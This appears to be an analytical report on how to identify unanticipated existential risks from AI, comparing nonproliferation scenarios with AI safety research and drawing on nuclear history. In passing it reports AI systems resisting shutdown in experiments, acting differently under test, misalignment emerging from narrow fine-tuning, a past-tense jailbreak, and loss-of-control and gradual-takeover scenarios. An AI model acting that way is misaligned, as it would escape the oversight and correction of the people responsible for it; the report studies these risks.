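# Unanticipated existential risks from AI and how analysts look for them

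## What makes an existential risk unanticipated

An existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Several research communities study such risks, and they start from different scenarios. Nonproliferation specialists, who work to stop the spread and use of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, have mostly asked how AI might help someone build or use such a weapon, attack computer networks, or destabilize the command of nuclear forces. AI safety researchers study how AI systems themselves can go wrong, and many of their concerns involve no weapon. Some dangers may not have occurred to either group. Finding out what the weapons scenarios leave out therefore requires reading work from other fields, then searching for kinds of failure that nobody has yet described.

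### Terms

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. He reserved the word "existential" for outcomes that are both global and final, those that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A nuclear war with no survivors would count, but Bostrom thought a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not. Extinction alone is a poor test because, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early. The second clause of Bostrom's definition also covers futures where people survive but have permanently lost most of what they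 could have achieved.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover, such as an engineered epidemic that killed five million people and then died out. Definitions of the threshold vary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets it at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and counts existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. Keeping the two terms separate is more useful here because this section is concerned with whether humanity could recover.

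A hazard is a potential source of harm. Chin distinguishes it from the event that releases the harm and the consequence that follows. With a biological weapon, the hazard is an AI model with advanced biological skills, the event is someone releasing a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. The same model could cause no harm if people used it only for medical research.

A failure mode is a particular way in which a system, or the people and institutions around it, can go wrong. For example, developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have found that putting such a request in the past tense can be enough to get around the training. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report gives this example in a survey of the science that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report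 defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks, whereas a narrow system such as a chess program performs one. ChatGPT, for example, can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry.

### Unanticipated by whom, and when

Whether an event is surprising depends on what the observer expected. Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan" for a consequential event outside what people expect, gives the example in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) of a turkey's slaughter, which is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015), the risk researcher Terje Aven turned this idea into a classification that distinguishes events nobody knew of, events that other people knew of but the analysts did not, and events that the analysts had considered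 but dismissed as too improbable.

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven contributed, illustrates the difference with the example of John, who drinks every day from a container that normally holds water. One day it holds poison. John may never have considered this possibility, though other people could have told him about it. Or a careful analysis may have listed the poison but ruled it out on physical grounds that turned out not to apply. The remedy in the first case is to ask other people, and in the second it is to check the assumptions used to rule out the poison.

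Whether a risk counts as unanticipated depends on the date as much as on the person. Until about 1960, according to the same guide, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this view, but they had used too little gas, and larger trials later showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode that way. Leaving open-air explosions off a list of hazards was consistent with the best evidence in 1955, but by 1975 it meant that an engineer had not kept up.

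Anyone claiming that a risk was unanticipated needs to specify who had not anticipated it and as of what date, and preferably cite a document as evidence. For nonproliferation, that document is a baseline list of the AI scenarios the field already covers. Safety engineers keep a similar document called a risk register. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that a register should record the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods that produced each entry, and every later change. With those details, a second reader can check whether a risk was really missing or just worded differently.

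A list of familiar risks can miss an unfamiliar combination of them. A blowout is an obvious entry in any risk analysis for an oil well. But the 2010 blowout that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, an example in the Norwegian guide, required a misread pressure test, a failure to notice fluid entering the well although the data showed it, a diverter that could not divert the gas, and a cutting valve that failed to seal the well. Whether that disaster counts as listed depends on how detailed the list is.

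### Three classes of unanticipated risk

Analysts can sort unanticipated risks into three classes by comparing each risk with the baseline list and then asking who else knew of it. The classes are risks known elsewhere, risks recently identified, and risks still unidentified.

Risks known elsewhere are ones that AI safety researchers have described but that nonproliferation scenarios omit. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a clear example under the heading of badly programmed superintelligence (an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over people). The AI's makers give it a mathematics problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant computer to solve it, killing everyone. A search for ways AI could help a proliferator would miss this scenario, because it involves no terrorist or hostile state and nobody wants a weapon.

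AI safety researchers have long been familiar with Bostrom's scenario. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats the analysis of catastrophic AI risk as its own research tradition, whose subjects include loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Much of that work remains qualitative, which makes it hard to use for ranking dangers. The set of unanticipated risks also changes over time. Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists loss of control beside cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A weapons specialist who works from that code has anticipated the scenario, at least in outline, while one who works from an older list has not.

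Recently identified risks are ones that nobody, in any field, had described until a short time ago. Emergent misalignment is a good candidate. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to make it better at a particular job. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on one narrow task can produce bad behaviour across a much wider range of subjects, far removed from the examples. The effect appears in models of different families and sizes, and researchers still disagree about why it happens. The studies that the paper cites as evidence of the effect's robustness date from 2025.

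Researchers had already shown by 2023 that fine-tuning could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Emergent misalignment was new in the breadth of its effect, which a description as general as "fine-tuning can damage safety" leaves out. It is also a failure mode, far short of an existential catastrophe. It belongs among the candidate risks, which a search has proposed but no one has yet shown to be serious or dismissed.

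It is logically impossible to give an example of an unidentified risk. *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (2018) uses a predicate, χ(x), which is true when a given observer can imagine the event x. Anyone who offers x as an example has imagined it, so χ(x) is true for that person and x is not unimaginable to them. Bostrom faced the same problem when he included "Something unforeseen" in his list of ways the world might end. Under that heading he named hazards such as supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, but he expressly excluded them from the category because somebody had foreseen them.

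There may still be existential risks that nobody has anticipated. Bostrom argues that physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so even if every physics disaster proposed so far is impossible, a more realistic one could remain undiscovered. This track record is a reason to allow for unforeseen risks, but it doesn't establish how much weight to give them.

### A named risk of unknown size

People often confuse two kinds of ignorance that call for different work. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its time, since people have to decide using the knowledge they have. The builders had identified the danger and its mechanism, and could settle by calculation whether it was real. Engineers call this a known unknown.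 An unknown unknown is a risk that nobody in the analysis has thought of, so there is not yet a question to settle by calculation. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) note that engineers already used both phrases in the 1950s, before Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made them famous at a news briefing in 2002.

The difference shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose an analyst lists n scenarios, gives scenario i a probability pᵢ and a harm hᵢ, and adds up the products:

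expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

The total risk estimated from n scenarios may be wrong because one of the probabilities is wrong, in which case better evidence about that scenario will improve the total. It may also be wrong because a scenario is missing, and more precise probabilities for the other n will not fix that. *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* makes the same distinction in terms of decision theory, separating ordinary uncertainty about how probability is spread over a set of possible events from a stronger kind, in which the set itself is incomplete.

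*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) likewise separates uncertainty about what the effects of powerful AI will be from uncertainty about how likely they are, but it uses catastrophic AI risks in general as an example of unknown unknowns. That use of the term seems too loose. Badly programmed superintelligence has had a name and a description for over twenty years, so it is a known unknown, although experts disagree about its probability, which remains very uncertain.

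*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. It need not be probable either, since how easily a person can picture a threat doesn't show how likely it is. Analysts can try to estimate the risk from threats they haven't listed, but this is difficult and has to rest on other evidence.

### Why general-purpose systems resist complete listing

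Engineers normally start a list of possible failures from a statement of what the product is for. An infusion pump, for example, feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The engineer knows the right rate, so they can ask what happens if the pump runs too fast or too slow, stops, or delivers the wrong drug, and then look for the faults that would cause each failure. The list may be long, but the pump's purpose limits what belongs on it.

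General-purpose AI has no single intended use on which to base a risk analysis. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety standards make identifying the intended use a key step in setting the scope of an analysis, and that most AI-specific standards date from the time of narrow systems. Other companies fine-tune a general-purpose model and reuse it in sectors that its developer may know little about, which blurs the line between producer and user. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people might misuse their systems. More work would fix that last problem, but it would not limit the scope of the analysis, because someone can always find another use for the system.

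The second difficulty is that models develop abilities nobody planned. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical parameters to make the model better at a task such as predicting the next word of a text, and the model gains skill at programming or chemistry as a by-product. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts traditional engineering, where the design dictates the function, with AI development, where developers have no complete blueprint of the system's internal logic that would let them predict what it will do.

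As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems can work for long stretches as agents, planning and using software tools, and they often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They have also proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing part of those companies' research. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. "Often" is a weaker standard than "reliably", so the two figures do not give an exact rate of progress. Still, anyone listing hazards for the February systems had much shorter stretches of unsupervised work to consider.

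Harm also depends on what surrounds the model. A model that only produces text poses different risks once a company connects it to a web browser, a payment account or a laboratory's ordering system. Ten tools, each of which may be present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations, even before counting differences among users. Laboratory testing covers a small part of this range. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable versions. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use than it seems.

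Chin describes risks that arise from interactions between several AI agents, where nobody can trace the harm to any one of them. An analyst who examined each agent separately might find nothing wrong. Because many products rely on a small number of models, one flaw can also cause failures in hospitals and banks at the same time. Neither industry would be likely to find this combination by listing its own hazards.

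Most existing safety tests look for risks that people have already identified. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) classifies 210 benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing AI systems. By its count, 170 test for established risks with predetermined triggers, and 33 look for new instances of risks that researchers anticipate but do not fully understand. Another 5 deal with problems that machine-learning specialists have documented but safety testers have mostly ignored, and only 2 search for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

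Part of the imbalance is inherent in fixed tests, because their designers must decide what to test for. The two exceptions are still encouraging. In one, researchers used a language model to write the test questions and discovered new failure modes. In the other, researchers put several AI agents in a shared environment and observed what interactions developed.

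## Listing the scenarios that nonproliferation work already covers

Publications since February 2024 supply seven entries for a baseline list of the AI scenarios that nonproliferation work covered by mid-2026:

| Entry | What AI would do | Who would cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon development | Help with research, acquisition, production, weaponisation or delivery | A state or group that wants a weapon |
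| Nuclear command and early warning | Give false warnings, shorten the time for decisions, or expose nuclear forces to attack | A nuclear-armed state, perhaps by mistake |
| Verification | Help hide a weapons programme, or help find one | A state breaking its commitments |
| Cyberattack | Find and exploit weaknesses in power grids, banks or hospitals | States, criminals or terrorists |
| Disinformation | Mislead leaders in a crisis, or spread panic after an attack | States or terrorists |
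| Spread of AI models | Put the abilities above into more hands | Smugglers, thieves, or developers who publish a model |
| Loss of control | Act against human wishes when people can no longer stop it | The AI system itself |

The last entry is a recent arrival, and some nonproliferation studies still leave it out.

### Help with making weapons

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) divides the making of a weapon into five stages. Research and development supplies the knowledge, and acquisition supplies the materials and equipment. Production scales up the output. Weaponisation turns the product into a usable weapon, and delivery gets it to the target. AI could help somewhat at every stage, if only by searching the literature or predicting equipment faults.

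But a proliferator, meaning a state or group trying to get such a weapon, has to succeed at all five stages. Suppose a group has a 1 in 2 chance of succeeding at research and a 1 in 10 chance at each of the other stages. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or 1 in 20,000. If AI made the research certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only to 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and AI might help with several stages at once, but the example shows why a chatbot's skill at answering research questions isn't enough to determine how much more likely an attack has become.

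Bajema and Zarka spent a year on their study, which the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored. They reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, ran a survey of about 150 questions and held a workshop on near-term scenarios. Respondents answered only the parts of the survey that matched their expertise, so the number of answers varied by weapon. Most core questions received 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

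The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It does more for states and groups that already have expertise and money than for beginners, who still lack materials, equipment and the practical skill learned only on the job. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is still fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction, and AI cannot produce it. The respondents thought AI would help attackers soonest with operational planning and disinformation.

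For biological weapons, Bajema and Zarka expect AI to give the most help to state programmes and to "mid-level" proliferators, scientists who know the field but have never made a weapon. Some of the people AI would help are therefore not yet on anyone's list of weapon makers.

With 17 respondents, one changed answer moves a result by about six percentage points, so the survey is better evidence of broad agreement than of exact proportions. The respondents answered no later than 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at long, unsupervised work, though the physical obstacles have probably changed less. Bajema and Zarka expect AI's role to grow sharply if it merges with robotics or starts to advance science on its own.

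The study covers developments over the next five to ten years and avoids "speculative scenario building", because it was meant to help officials with limited money choose among threats. That scope seems reasonable for the purpose, but it makes the study weak evidence about other dangers, since questions about the stages of weapon development will mostly produce answers about weapons. The study contains no scenario in which AI escapes human control.

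### Nuclear command and early warning

Much of the scholarship on AI and nuclear weapons concerns existing nuclear forces. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, cite several works on command, strategic stability and escalation, but find little systematic research on whether language models could help a country acquire nuclear weapons.

In the popular version of the command scenario, an AI launches the missiles. Researchers at King's College London drew new attention to it by running simulated international crises in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that discusses the experiment, argues that this fear has crowded out more realistic ones. US commanders don't plan to hand the launch decision to AI. The Heritage Foundation's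 *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes General Anthony Cotton, who told the Senate as head of US Strategic Command that AI would speed up decisions but "remain subordinate" to human authority.

A human in charge can still act on bad information. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a missile attack, and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, rightly ignored the warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report that draws on workshops with more than 300 people, describes how AI could make such a moment worse. An AI system might report an attack without giving the officer any way to trace the reason. Faster systems would leave less time to check, and people under pressure tend to defer to a machine. If the officer's country then put its forces on alert, the other side might read the alert as preparation for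 a strike, even though neither side wants a nuclear war.

AI might also weaken deterrence by finding the weapons a country relies on for retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. A country that saw a rival approaching such a breakthrough might attack before the rival achieved it. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks, and they revisited the argument in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

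### Hiding and finding secret programmes

A state can assemble a nuclear weapon in a small laboratory, so the last stages of a programme are hard to observe. Making fissile material, however, usually takes large plants or releases detectable emissions. Allison and Herzog explain that this is why monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material.

AI could help both secret nuclear weapons programmes and those trying to detect them. Language models might replace some of the specialists that a secret programme would otherwise need, and better manufacturing tools might let it use smaller buildings. Governments use AI to search satellite images and trade records, and the body preparing to monitor the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder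 and Parachini, 2026) describes similar benefits and risks across all these weapons. AI could improve detection and crisis response, but it could also make the weapons more sophisticated.

Allison and Herzog express the contest as a simple difference:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P(t) is a proliferator's ability to avoid detection at time t, D(t) is the ability of other countries and inspectors to detect it, and RAI is the "Relative Advantage Index". A positive RAI favours hiding. In the model, P starts at 20 and D at 50, which gives an RAI of −30 and reflects a general view that detection is currently ahead. P grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, because commercial competition keeps improving the tools. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991.

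If P gained 8 points a year while D stood still, the index would reach zero in 3.75 years. The steps matter because a single 15-point improvement in detection during that time would delay the crossing by just under two years. Allison and Herzog did not measure their starting values either. They offer the model as a way to organise thinking, and say the main problem is not knowing how fast either curve will move.

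### Cyberattack and disinformation

In the worst cyber scenarios that the Federation of American Scientists describes, attackers use AI to find the most important points in a power grid or financial network, time the disruptions for the greatest effect and adapt as the defenders respond. A power failure can then bring down communications and hospitals. A government unsure who attacked might also retaliate against the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage because much critical infrastructure runs on old software that its operators cannot easily update.

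Disinformation appears on the list mostly as something that could make other threats worse. A false report could push leaders towards escalation in a nuclear crisis, or increase the panic after a small biological or chemical attack. The Federation also considers a slower harm, the gradual loss of trust in sources of information, which is harder to classify as an attack.

### The spread of AI models

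Some recent work treats advanced AI itself as the thing to contain. An early example is *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), known as the Gladstone report after the company Gladstone AI. It was written for the US State Department, though its first page carries a disclaimer that the views are not the department's. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) outlines the proposed sequence: export controls and other interim safeguards, then stronger government oversight, a legal regime under a new US regulator, and finally an international one. *Defense in Depth* compares policies by "AI breakout timelines". Nuclear specialists use "breakout" for a rush to build a bomb; here the timeline is how long an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the best in existence.

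They also urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers produced in training that a user needs to run the model. They explained in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the safety restrictions, and that nobody can reverse a release. Greg Allen, a policy analyst TIME consulted, sympathised with the worry but pointed out that developers could move to countries where US law doesn't apply.

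*Superintelligence Strategy* works out the comparison with weapons control in more detail. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of nonproliferation measure, each with a precedent:

- Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, as they do with fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.
- Developers would guard model weights as governments guard sensitive weapons information.
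- AI companies would detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

These measures target terrorists and small "pariah" states. The proposed strategy for great powers is deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

Some analysts don't want to restrict every technology with military uses. They think a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers, they see a case for limiting its spread only when the damage could be catastrophic, and they regard localised dangers as debatable.

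The Gladstone report acknowledges a weak point in the comparison with uranium. As programmers find more efficient methods, a given level of AI ability needs less computing power, so controls on chips could eventually stop working. Weights are even harder to control, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so an inspector who counts the stock will find nothing missing.

### Loss of control, old and new

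AI researchers had thought about loss of control before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that a machine with human abilities "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The mathematician I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine rapidly and repeatedly improves its own design.

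Bostrom's 2002 account of a badly programmed superintelligence belongs to the same tradition. The Federation of American Scientists traces a more general argument to papers by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. The argument is that a system with almost any ambitious goal has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both make success more likely. A goal that sounds harmless could then lead to people being harmed, even without a malicious programmer or a human enemy.

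It reached nonproliferation officials much later. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone began briefing the US government on AI in 2021. They told TIME that officials agreed about the danger but kept saying it was some other department's job. Late that year they found a willing listener in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. In October 2022, more than seventy years after Turing's remark, the bureau invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored.

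Gladstone won the contract, worth $250,000, and delivered a 247-page report in February 2024 after speaking with more than 200 officials, experts and employees of AI companies. The report, written for a nonproliferation office, divided the danger into weaponisation, which was familiar to weapons specialists, and loss of control, a long-standing concern of AI safety researchers. The State Department did not tell TIME what it decided after that.

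ABC 17 News reported that Gladstone had also asked experts at leading AI companies how likely an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" was during 2024. Their estimates ranged from 4% to 20%. No such incident occurred, but even the highest estimate implied an 80% chance that none would. Gladstone warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased, which is a better reason to give them little weight than the lack of an incident.

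More papers in this literature have since covered loss of control, though not all do. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a section in their 2025 nonproliferation chapter, but Bajema and Zarka left it out later that year. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists described a fast version, in which AI automates AI research and soon advances faster than its overseers can follow, and a slow one, in which people gradually hand over control. The Federation judged that current systems did not appear to have all the abilities such a scenario requires. It also reported a dispute over experiments in which models resist shutdown. Critics say many of the test situations are artificial and invite the behaviour.

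*Converging Risks* is probably the best single baseline, because it covers biology, nuclear weapons, cyberattack, information and loss of control together. It accepts that more capable AI might generate entirely new threats, but adds that "we do not primarily focus on those pathways here". It also holds that AI is mainly making existing categories of harm easier and faster, and is not currently creating new ones. By contrast, Claims Journal's headline on the Gladstone report said that AI was already creating new categories of weapons of mass destruction. The Federation's position fits the weapons scenarios better, since most of them describe familiar attacks with an AI assistant, but it is little help in judging whether the list is complete.

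### Five questions for a candidate risk

Most of the scenarios share a few assumptions, and each assumption suggests a question that an analyst can put to a candidate risk.

Would the harm still happen if nobody wanted it? Bajema and Zarka call intent the "linchpin" of a threat, because a dangerous ability does nothing until somebody decides to use it. The Federation of American Scientists builds the same idea into a formula:

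risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat = intent × capability

If intent means what some person or government wants, a disaster that nobody wants has an intent of zero, so the whole product is zero however capable the AI is. Applied literally, the formula would give Bostrom's runaway mathematics machine a score of zero. The Federation warns against reading the formula as a literal equation, but that warning is easy to overlook once somebody puts the formula into a spreadsheet. The Federation also discusses how poor training and oversight could turn an AI system into a threat of its own.

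Analysts can sort scenarios by whether the harm requires a weapon. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons clearly count, and a program written to wreck a power grid is close enough to count. An AI system that runs a company or advises a minister is not a weapon by any ordinary definition, so arms control officials have no reason to inspect it.

Analysts next ask whether the danger depends on a scarce material that authorities can count or withhold, as nuclear weapons depend on fissile material. In AI, the closest equivalent is chips. If the danger comes from a model that thousands of people already have on their computers, or from the ordinary use of a legal product, authorities may have no such material left to withhold.

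An analyst should also ask whether the event would have an identifiable date, as a detonation, launch or blackout does. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a loss of control with no such date, in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another to AI because each step saves time or money. A warning system triggered only by an attack would not detect this process.

Finally, is there a government or group that others could hold responsible? Deterrence and treaties require somebody to threaten, reassure or bargain with. The Federation points out that an AI system outside human control would undermine both. A harm that arises from thousands of separate, lawful decisions might also undermine them.

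Screening risks with these questions sometimes gives the wrong result. A nuclear war that starts with a false alarm fails the test of intent, yet it has been on the list for decades. A terrorist attack with a biological weapon is also on the list, though it may involve no responsible state. One unusual answer is therefore only a reason to check the written scenarios again, but several make it much less likely that existing institutions are watching for the risk, because they look for weapons, materials and culprits.

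Two cases from *Superintelligence Strategy* show the difference. In the first, an AI that has escaped human control takes over robots and uses them to release biological weapons. The culprit is new, but the attack still involves a weapon and happens on a particular date, and measures against biological attack would be of some use. In the second, people gradually hand decisions over to AI, which falls outside nonproliferation work on all five questions. It requires no malice, weapon or guarded material, happens on no particular day and leaves nobody to punish. *Converging Risks* still describes this case, but Bajema and Zarka's study does not.

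## How earlier catastrophic hazards were missed and later found

In 1942 physicists considered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb test was more than twice as powerful as physicists had predicted. In the early 1980s, decades after governments had begun planning for nuclear war, scientists worked out that smoke from burning cities could cool the whole planet. In December 2024 biologists warned against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some of these biologists had previously hoped to build them.

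### Igniting the atmosphere

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the first worry about igniting the atmosphere to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, where the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air until its nitrogen nuclei fused. The energy released might then heat the air nearby and spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, thought this very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer still took a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory, and they agreed that the question needed experiments. When the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

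Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the argument in a secret report in 1946. A fire can spread through the air only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation, so they calculated a ratio:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The reaction dies out if this number is above 1. They found that it always was, although it fell as the temperature rose. Where they had no data, they tended to assume the more dangerous case. For example, one version of the calculation assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that collided would react.

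They were less sure at the end. The historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes them admitting a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way and calling further work "highly desirable". Before an underwater test that year, Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, also warned that even the best minds could not imagine everything that might happen in such new territory.

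Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the measurements in the early 1950s, with an accelerator it built for the purpose. Alexander Zucker, who worked on the experiment, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the team directly why the data mattered. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the error was on the safe side. In 1979 two scientists at Livermore, the other main US weapons laboratory, asked what it would take to ignite the oceans. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and the bomb would have to be 20 million megatons.

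Ignition was a known unknown, which makes it a useful comparison for the other three cases. Wiescher and Langanke point out, however, that the 1946 analysis left out a reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere worldwide. The reaction could not have ignited the air, so people who were asking only about ignition had little reason to look for it.

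### Castle Bravo

The United States exploded the Castle Bravo device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the predicted yield at 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield at 15. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives a predicted yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, so the actual yield was nearly double the top of that range.

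Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test spread over 7,000 square miles. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that about 665 islanders received too much radiation and that the authorities had to evacuate three atolls. This was nowhere near an existential catastrophe, but it is relevant because the bomb's designers were the leading experts on the subject, had a detailed model, and still made a badly wrong prediction.

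Most histories, including one from Brookings, a Washington think tank, attribute the bomb's extra yield to the lithium in its fuel. The fuel contained two forms of the metal, lithium-6 and lithium-7. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a powerful fusion fuel, and fast enough neutrons can also split lithium-7 to make tritium. The designers knew about the first reaction but supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert.

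Bates and Chadwick of Los Alamos, in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024), call the lithium-7 explanation false. They agree that physicists knew little about the reaction at the time. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the reaction's cross section, a measure of how likely it is, at 50 millibarns, but for only one of the ways it can happen. By July a Los Alamos report had raised the figure to 325 millibarns, close to the modern value. But when Los Alamos simulated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Livermore got similar results with its own codes.

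Bates and Chadwick don't publish a figure for lithium-7's share, so outsiders cannot check the claim in detail. Still, results from two laboratories using separate codes are better evidence than a story repeated from book to book. The designers discovered within moments of the explosion that they were wrong, but seventy years later nobody can say for certain what the mistake was. Bates and Chadwick suspect the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they think the real cause may never be fully understood.

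Castle Bravo is also relevant to how much to trust the ignition calculation, since both predictions came from Los Alamos. Any risk estimate has to allow for the chance that the calculation is wrong. The 1946 report did this by exaggerating the danger where data were missing, whereas the Bravo prediction was a best guess that could be too high or too low.

### Nuclear winter

The United States and the Soviet Union had spent decades building nuclear arsenals to deter each other before, in 1982 and 1983, scientists outside the weapons laboratories described how fires from a nuclear war might affect the climate.

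The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, describes how a nuclear war could cause harvests to fail even in countries that took no part in it. Nuclear explosions start fires, and large fires in cities can merge into firestorms that carry soot upwards. Rain and settling clear smoke from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay for years because it is above the weather. There it absorbs sunlight, which makes the ground below darker and colder.

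The first models of nuclear war's effect on the climate predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that larger studies in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions but still found that a war between the superpowers would be catastrophic for the climate. It also describes how scientists repeated the work from 2007 with today's smaller arsenals. They found that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the Earth at least as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. One study of a war between India and Pakistan predicted a decade of poorer rice harvests in China.

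The National Academies' report gives no death toll for nuclear winter. The energyskeptic blog post *Environmental effects of nuclear winter* cites other researchers' estimates of one to five billion deaths, but these figures are second-hand and mostly show how widely estimates vary. Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive, so whether nuclear winter is an existential risk depends on whether the survivors could rebuild.

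Researchers mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. The National Academies list the gaps in knowledge: how much flammable material a modern city contains, how high the smoke would rise, and how much of it rain would remove on the way up. The committee proposed four scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and did no modelling of its own. It also noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than today's stockpiles could supply. That objection weakens the oldest estimates more than those based on current arsenals.

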